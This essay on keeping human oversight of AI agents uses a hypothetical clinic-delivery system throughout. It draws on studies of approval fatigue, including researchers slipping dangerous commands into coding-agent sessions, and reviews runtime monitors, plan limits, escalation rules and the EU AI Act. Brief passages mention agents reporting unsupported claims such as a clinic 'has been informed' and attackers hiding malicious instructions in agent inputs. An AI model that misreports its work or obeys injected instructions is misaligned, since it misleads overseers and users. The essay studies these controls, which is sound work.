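Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked with a coding agent that kept asking for permission to run commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one requested command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

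Anthropic used these figures to justify making the AI reviewer the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the coordinator. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not what for, which weakens the argument that people who expect scrutiny will take care. Still, the coordinator might stay alert for longer, because the coordinator gets 30 plans spread over a week, while the testers got 50 requests in one sitting.

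A similar decline seems to happen over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had written. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. But approvals rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date, so better agents probably don't explain all of the increase.

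A visible failure can restore attention, though perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task with an obvious failure. When one sound task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but a coordinator who finds a bad plan one day may well have relaxed again by the next.

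Relying more on an agent isn't always careless. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code relied less on manual approval and more on interruption. They skipped manual approval altogether in over 40% of sessions and interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 20% and 5% for new users. Anthropic's own staff had good reason to intervene less, because the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025. Their interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 over the same period.

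### Twenty seconds for each target

The best-known report of very brief approval comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used to help identify targets. According to six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to Abraham, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The officers also said that the army knew, from checking a sample, that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

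The army disputed this account. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom its forces may attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

The army and the officers disagree about what Lavender is, but both could be accurate about how people approved targets, since the army described its rules and the officers described what they did. If the officers are right, the short review time was only part of the problem, because someone who spent ten minutes confirming only that a target was male would still approve every man the system had wrongly marked.

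The officers' account doesn't necessarily imply a responsibility gap. If commanders knew that about one target in ten was wrong and accepted this way of working, they understood the system well enough to answer for the results. Blaming only the officer who had 20 seconds to decide would turn that officer into a moral crumple zone.

### What an approval rate can show

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many people click without reading, but acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

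Suppose that 5% of the clinic system's plans are faulty and that the coordinator catches 60% of them, roughly the share of excessive actions that Yan's most successful group blocked. Of the 30 plans each week, an average of 1.5 are faulty. The coordinator catches 0.9 of these and approves the other 0.6, which adds up to 30 faulty plans approved in a 50-week year. If the coordinator never rejects a sound plan, the approval rate is 97%.

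Quite different situations would produce the same rate:

| Share of plans that are faulty | Share of faulty plans caught | Approval rate | Faulty plans carried out per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 97% | 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 97% | 0.6 |
| 30% | 10% | 97% | 8.1 |

The first coordinator is perfect and the third is nearly useless, but their logs look the same.

The 60% may be too high. If the coordinator did only as well as the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, about 0.9 faulty plans would go ahead each week. At the rate of Anthropic's testers, 1.3 would. None of these studies involved delivery plans, so the figures give only a rough range.

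A high rejection rate doesn't prove that someone is careful either. The people in Yan's experiment who were asked to approve each action also blocked about 6% of the actions that the user's task required. A coordinator who made that mistake at the same rate would reject 1.7 sound plans a week along with the 0.9 faulty ones, so most of their rejections would be wrong.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This is some evidence for plan approval, because people apparently think harder about a plan than about one of many small requests. But Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were faulty. Users might also reject a plan because reading it made them realise they wanted something else.

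The coordinator won't learn much from experience either. In the example, each plan has a 2% chance of being faulty and going ahead. If faults occur independently, the chance that no faulty plan goes ahead in a week of 30 plans is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so the coordinator can't tell from a good week whether they reviewed the plans carefully or were lucky.

### Who can answer for a plan?

Approving a plan makes the coordinator responsible for some of its results but not others. If the plan includes an order for 4,000 thermometers for a clinic with two nurses, the coordinator can understand the problem, has a chance to stop it, and can hardly object to being blamed for letting it through. They're much less able to answer for the missing order for clinic 14, or for the wording of an email the system wrote after the approval.

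Tracing requires only one suitable person, who doesn't have to be the approver. The manager who chose the clinic system may be better placed, because a manager can look at months of results, ask the integrator what happens when a stock report goes missing, and decide how long the coordinator gets to read each plan. If the manager does this and accepts responsibility for the outcomes, the system could meet the tracing condition even if the coordinator is careless. If the manager leaves it all to the coordinator because "a human approves everything", there may be no suitable person.

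## What must be added to plan approval?

The clinic coordinator controls a plan during the three minutes they spend reading it. To control what happens the rest of the week, the agency has to decide some things before any plan arrives and check others after the plans have run.

### Limits on each plan

The ICRC proposes limiting what an autonomous weapon may strike, for how long, over what area and on what scale. An agency can limit its delivery plans in much the same way, though it has to choose the numbers itself.

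| What the ICRC would limit | A similar limit on a clinic plan |
|---|---|
| Types of target | Only orders, delivery stops and messages, with no substitutes for medicines |
| Duration | The plan expires two hours after approval |
| Scale | At most 40 actions and £3,000 |
| Area | Changes to deliveries at no more than ten clinics |
| Situations of use | No postponement of insulin or vaccines without a separate decision |

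Each limit addresses a particular weakness of approval. The ban on substitutes keeps out medicines of the wrong strength, the expiry time matters most on days without replanning, and the cap on actions stops the developer from letting plans grow.

The idea has a precedent in the weapons debate. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) lists "boxed autonomy" among the control policies that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed. Under this policy, a person confines the system to an operational box, and it works freely inside.

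A developer can easily weaken a box by counting "restock the northern clinics" as one action, which makes a cap of 40 actions almost meaningless, so the agency should define an action as one order, one stop or one message. The orchestrator also shouldn't be the only component enforcing the limits, since it may lose an instruction when its history is summarised. Paduraru and colleagues place a separate check between an agent's decision and its execution, which can allow, rewrite or block the action. They also give each agent only the capabilities it needs. A messaging service without permission to buy anything couldn't place an order even if the orchestrator instructed it to.

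Limits on single plans, even when well enforced, don't restrict the combined effect of many plans. Thirty plans a week at £3,000 each come to £90,000, and each can postpone a rural delivery without breaking any limit in the table.

### A stop that works between approvals

The coordinator's off switch can work between approvals only if there is also a trigger that doesn't depend on the orchestrator's own reports and a safe state for the system to stop in.

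*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes such an arrangement for AI agents that control physical machines. A separate software layer monitors each action, interrupts it if something abnormal happens, and starts a recovery or a rollback. It also lets a person override the agent and keeps a log. In the clinic system, an alarm from one clinic's refrigerator could go straight to this layer, which would hold back vaccines for that clinic while other vans finished their rounds.

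Some interruptions are more urgent than others. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, includes a queue for human decisions that accounts for how long each action can be reversed. If a wholesaler accepts cancellations until the evening but a van leaves in five minutes, the coordinator should hear about the van first.

The coordinator also needs some protection against false reports. Paduraru and colleagues would divide an agent's final response into separate claims, link each one to evidence in the record, and calculate the share without adequate support. They would also count the unsupported claims that later steps rely on. An email in the outbox would support the claim that the system had written to clinic 14, but the claim that clinic 14 "has been informed" would require a reply.

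### Rules that count across plans

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that rules for AI agents should apply to whole sequences of actions. Reading a customer database may be harmless, and so may sending an email outside the company, but an agent that does the first and then the second may have leaked the data.

They write each rule as a function,

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1],

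where *A* is the agent, *P* is the path it has taken so far, *s\** is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a record shared across all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. Ideally, software outside the agent calculates this before the action happens. It then lets the action pass, blocks it and ends the task, or "steers" the agent by giving it a hint or asking a person to decide.

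Ordinary access permissions usually ignore *P*. They can block an agent from sending email altogether, but they can't allow email until the agent reads the database and block it from then on. Instructions in a prompt make a bad action less likely but don't prevent it.

One of the example rules blocks a high-risk agent's external actions unless a human approval appears somewhere earlier on the path. Taken literally, a single approval in the morning would permit every external action for the rest of the run. A stricter rule would require an approval that covers the particular action and hasn't expired.

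For the clinics, software could keep the week's postponements in Σ. Suppose it steers any plan that would raise the average number of postponements per rural clinic more than 0.25 above the average per town clinic. Five postponements among 20 rural clinics average exactly 0.25, so the software first steers the sixth plan, on Monday afternoon. The orchestrator must then postpone four town deliveries instead of a rural one. If the orchestrator otherwise reasons as before, the software steers nine of the week's 30 plans.

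| | Rural deliveries postponed | Town deliveries postponed | Average per rural clinic | Average per town clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 30 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| With the rule | 21 | 36 | 1.05 | 0.9 |

The rule makes the burden nearly equal, but it raises total postponements from 30 to 57. One remote clinic could also be postponed five times without this showing in the averages, so the agency might limit each clinic to two postponements.

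Adding rules has a cost of its own. Kaptein and colleagues combine the results into the probability that an action breaks at least one rule:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

If ten rules each give a result of 0.1, the combined result *v* is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The software might then block an action that no single rule would have stopped. The recommended approach is to run new rules first in a mode that records problems without intervening.

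There is little evidence so far about how well such rules work. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and the working version they describe comes from Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated. That version's scores indicate how serious a concern is, but they aren't yet calibrated probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues also list gradual drift as an open problem, because every step may score below the threshold. The clinic rule avoids this problem only because someone already knew what to count.

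To decide which requirements software can enforce while a system runs, Koch and Wellbrock ask whether the software can observe the event before or as it happens, whether the rule is clear enough to apply automatically, and whether the software can intervene early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task. They also ask whether records would let someone reconstruct what happened, so that an audit can cover what live enforcement misses.

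A count of postponements passes all these tests. A rule about broken refrigerators fails the first unless the refrigerators have sensors. "Treat the clinics fairly" fails the second because people disagree about what fairness requires. Koch and Wellbrock would leave such requirements to human judgement.

### The normative agenda

Somebody therefore has to decide whether the clinics should share delays equally and how much inequality is too much. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener, Langer and Laux propose that the person who delegates work to an agent should write such decisions down before the agent starts. They call the result a *normative agenda*. It typically has four kinds of content, shown here with entries for the clinic system:

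| Content | What it covers | Clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and which purpose comes first when they conflict | Keep every clinic supplied; preventing shortages of essential medicines comes before saving fuel |
| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | Stay within the limits on each plan |
| Considerations | Values and duties to weigh when the rules don't settle a case | Rural and town clinics should share delays |
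| Escalation triggers | When the agent must hand a decision to a person | A clinic sends no stock report, or a plan leaves someone short of medicine |

The last row addresses two problems that approval alone doesn't solve. The coordinator would now learn that clinic 14's stock report is missing, instead of receiving a plan that omits the clinic's order without explanation. The agency could also require the orchestrator to present at least two options whenever a clinic has to go short, so that the coordinator sees a choice between clinics and not just "Clinic 14: Thursday".

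An agenda is more than a list of rules, because a consideration can favour an action and still give way to something else. The AI secretary that Baum and colleagues describe may decline unsolicited media requests, but not if the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. Likewise, a town clinic that is about to run out of insulin shouldn't have to wait because of the duty to share delays.

An agent won't necessarily follow a written agenda, so Baum and colleagues rely on three kinds of mechanism: training that makes the agent responsive to reasons, constraints built into its decision-making, and external safeguards such as monitors and restricted access. The evidence on lost instructions suggests that the clinic agency should depend heavily on the external safeguards.

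The agency can test whether the mechanisms work by simulating the same week twice, once with the duty of equal supply in the agenda and once without it. If the orchestrator proposes the same plans both times, the mechanisms aren't working.

### Friday's inspection

Nobody can foresee every case, so Baum and colleagues expect people to revise the agenda repeatedly. In the *specification* phase a person writes the agenda, at *runtime* the agent acts under it, and during *inspection* the person compares what happened with what they wanted. The person then uses that comparison to write the next version. Baum and colleagues call this a spiral because each round should make the agenda more precise.

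For the clinics, the manager and the coordinator could spend an hour every Friday reviewing the week's rural and town deliveries. The running rule already counts postponements, so they would look for what it misses, such as rural clinics getting half-loads or older stock. They might discover that they care about something nobody wrote down. They might also find a case the agenda didn't settle, or hear a complaint from a nurse whose clinic did badly.

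Baum and colleagues say the technology must meet three demands for this to work:

- *Articulability*: people can express the agenda as reasons with exceptions, without flattening it into a closed list of rules.
- *Inspectability*: people can compare long sequences of actions with the agenda. A million explanations that nobody has time to read wouldn't be enough.
- *Modifiability*: a revision reaches the running system reliably and soon enough to matter. If Friday's change took effect a month later, the next three inspections would examine plans made under the old agenda.

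They think current systems probably don't meet these demands in any substantial sense. They conclude that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent requires all three and the technology can't provide them, people should postpone using the agent. The clinic agency could start with a less drastic step and let the system arrange routine deliveries of dressings while staff continue to plan the insulin.

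Their account is also limited to one person supervising one or more agents. It doesn't extend to agents that negotiate with each other, several people who share oversight, or an institution as the responsible party. A composed system that an agency runs could fall outside it for more than one of these reasons. Naming one manager as the owner of the agenda would help, but it wouldn't settle how the coordinator, the developer and the service providers share responsibility.

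### Owing an answer without being at fault

Suppose the agency wrote a careful agenda and inspected the results every Friday, but a patient ran out of insulin for a reason nobody could have foreseen. Under *strict moral answerability*, the manager still owes the patient an answer.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and that they had no such opportunity if the harm was unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply from an earlier paper by Kiener: the manager had the opportunity to take precautions against shortages in general, and doing so is already a way of responding to the reasons against letting patients go without medicine.

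The manager can answer by justifying the decision, by admitting a mistake and offering an excuse, or by showing that the system didn't cause the shortage or that preventing it was never part of their role. If none of these is true, they can apologise. Blame is appropriate only if the answer fails, which makes strict answerability less harsh than it sounds. A patient's family may want more than an explanation, though, and Baum and colleagues leave compensation as a separate question.

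When something goes wrong, they distinguish four types of failure:

| Failure | Clinic example | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The manager never wrote down the duty of equal supply | The manager |
| Translation | The agenda contains the duty, but the software can't represent it properly | The provider |
| Compliance | The software represents the duty, but the orchestrator ignores it | The provider |
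| Inspection | Nobody reads the weekly totals, or the system can't produce them | The manager if nobody reads them; the provider if the system can't produce them |

More than one party can be fully answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues argue that holding the provider more responsible does not make the manager less responsible. This should make it harder for each company to blame the others, although someone still has to decide whom the family should ask first.

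They also consider moral luck. Two managers might write equally careful agendas, and only one might have a week that exposes a gap. Under strict answerability, both managers must answer for any harm within their role. Luck can still affect whether a manager has a good answer, but an unforeseeable gap can be an excuse.

A more practical objection is that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control. A manager could sign a form every Friday without reading the totals, just as a coordinator can approve plans without reading them. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't prevent this. They claim only that it makes the illusion easier to identify, because people can check whether an agenda contains real reasons and whether anyone has compared it with what the system did.

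An agency could go further and test the coordinator who approves its plans. Once a week, the software could present a plan with a known fault and block it from being carried out. If the coordinator caught 60% of 50 such plans in a year, the agency would know the coordinator's true detection rate to within about 14 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise, but an ordinary approval log can't provide one at all.

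### Giving the approver enough authority

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to turn the tracking and tracing conditions into something engineers could design. They proposed four properties:

1. The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain*, which sets out where it can work and where it ought to, and the AI stays within it.
2. The people and the AI have compatible understandings of the task, the situation and each other's abilities.
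3. The relevant people have the ability and authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect the AI's actions to decisions by people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The plan limits and the agenda provide much of the first property. The second requires more careful wording, so that the messaging service and the coordinator use a word like "informed" in the same sense.

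For the third property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow a principle from research on human–machine systems, which can be written as:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

People should have authority only over what they can control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. The coordinator has authority over all 40 actions in a plan and signs for them, but can properly judge only a few in three minutes. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe the same problem in a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off the AI's recommendations.

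The agency can restore the balance between the coordinator's ability and responsibility by changing both. Training would increase the coordinator's ability, especially if it covered how the forecasts fail and what each service does when information is missing. The agency could also stop holding the coordinator responsible for emails the system writes after approval.

The coordinator should also have the authority to change the agenda with immediate effect, because a person who notices an unfair pattern but can only reject plans has to reject them one by one. A coordinator under pressure might use that power just to make the afternoon easier, so the manager should review every change on Friday.

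The fourth property requires that people know when they are making a decision with moral implications, and that others can find the human decisions that led to a problem when something goes wrong. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, because the links to those decisions have to be open to inspection.

Records of whole runs can supply the second direction. Paduraru and colleagues log each message, action and use of memory, check the log against explicit rules, and identify the first step that broke one. An investigator can then replay the run. For clinic 14, the investigator might trace the problem back to the moment when the forecasting service treated a missing report as zero use, but could trace it to a person only if the log also recorded who had accepted that setting. Paduraru and colleagues had not yet reported an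 empirical study of their method.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary, so a system that completely lacks one isn't under meaningful human control. But they don't consider the four sufficient. Each property is a matter of degree, and they give no general answer to how much is enough.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Baum and colleagues describe it, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

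- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

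None of these provisions requires a person to approve every plan. Approval helps a person override a plan before it starts, but helps much less with monitoring it afterwards. Kaptein and colleagues argue that sending every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier. According to the National Law Review, it postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and critical infrastructure. Leaseurope, the leasing industry federation, reported a date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real, and thinks that the Act demands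 too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time.

Software that schedules deliveries to clinics isn't obviously high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 may never apply to the agency. If it did, the agency might also take on a provider's duties, as a deployer can when it substantially modifies a high-risk system. Baum and colleagues say it's unclear whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification.

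### Do these measures cost too much speed?

An agency buys a system like this to save time, but it now has to write an agenda, maintain rules and meet every Friday. Redrawing the nine plans affected by the fairness rule, at ten minutes each, adds another 90 minutes of planning a week, during which some vans may wait.

Kaptein and colleagues treat this as a trade-off. An organisation should get as much useful work as it can from its agents while keeping the expected number of violations below a limit it sets. Software that blocked every action would commit no violations, but it would also do no work. Koch and Wellbrock similarly warn that overly aggressive checks can reduce success without making a system much more trustworthy.

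But checks don't always slow the work down. Koch and Wellbrock cite *ToolSafe*, a study in which intervening at individual steps reduced agents' harmful use of tools by 65% on average. The interventions also helped agents complete more of their legitimate tasks when attackers hid malicious instructions in the agents' inputs. An agent that ignores a malicious instruction is more likely to finish its real task. The clinics face few such attacks, so they would probably gain less.

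The agency can also save time by asking for fewer approvals. Suppose 1,000 of the week's 1,200 actions are routine, easy to cancel and within every limit, and the agency lets them go ahead without review. The coordinator's 90 minutes would then allow 27 seconds for each of the remaining 200 actions. Even if the Friday meeting took an hour of those 90 minutes, the coordinator would have nine seconds per action, twice as long as now.

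### Could the agency drop approval altogether?

Approval can still have a role even if limits, rules and inspections provide most of the control. Liu and Xu would let AI make low-risk, routine decisions by itself, require human supervision for moderate risks, and leave the final decision to people when the risks are high. Kaptein and colleagues treat approval as one step that a rule can call for when needed, not as a system of governance. For them, the important choices are when to ask, what to show the person, and what the person's approval then permits.

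This is a good argument against asking the coordinator to approve every order of bandages. It's weaker for decisions that depend on facts or values outside the system. No rule would have stopped the vaccines for clinic 9 if the only warning was a phone call to the coordinator. Kaptein and colleagues accept that a person who sees what an agent has done so far can make judgements that no rule can replicate. Baum and colleagues also want the agenda to work alongside human intervention, and its escalation triggers determine when a person steps in.

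The agency could therefore keep requiring approval for actions it can't undo, situations the agenda doesn't cover, and choices about who goes short of medicine. It should phase out approval for other actions, starting with those whose results it can check. If the Friday inspections stop or the weekly totals become unreliable, it should require approval for those actions again.
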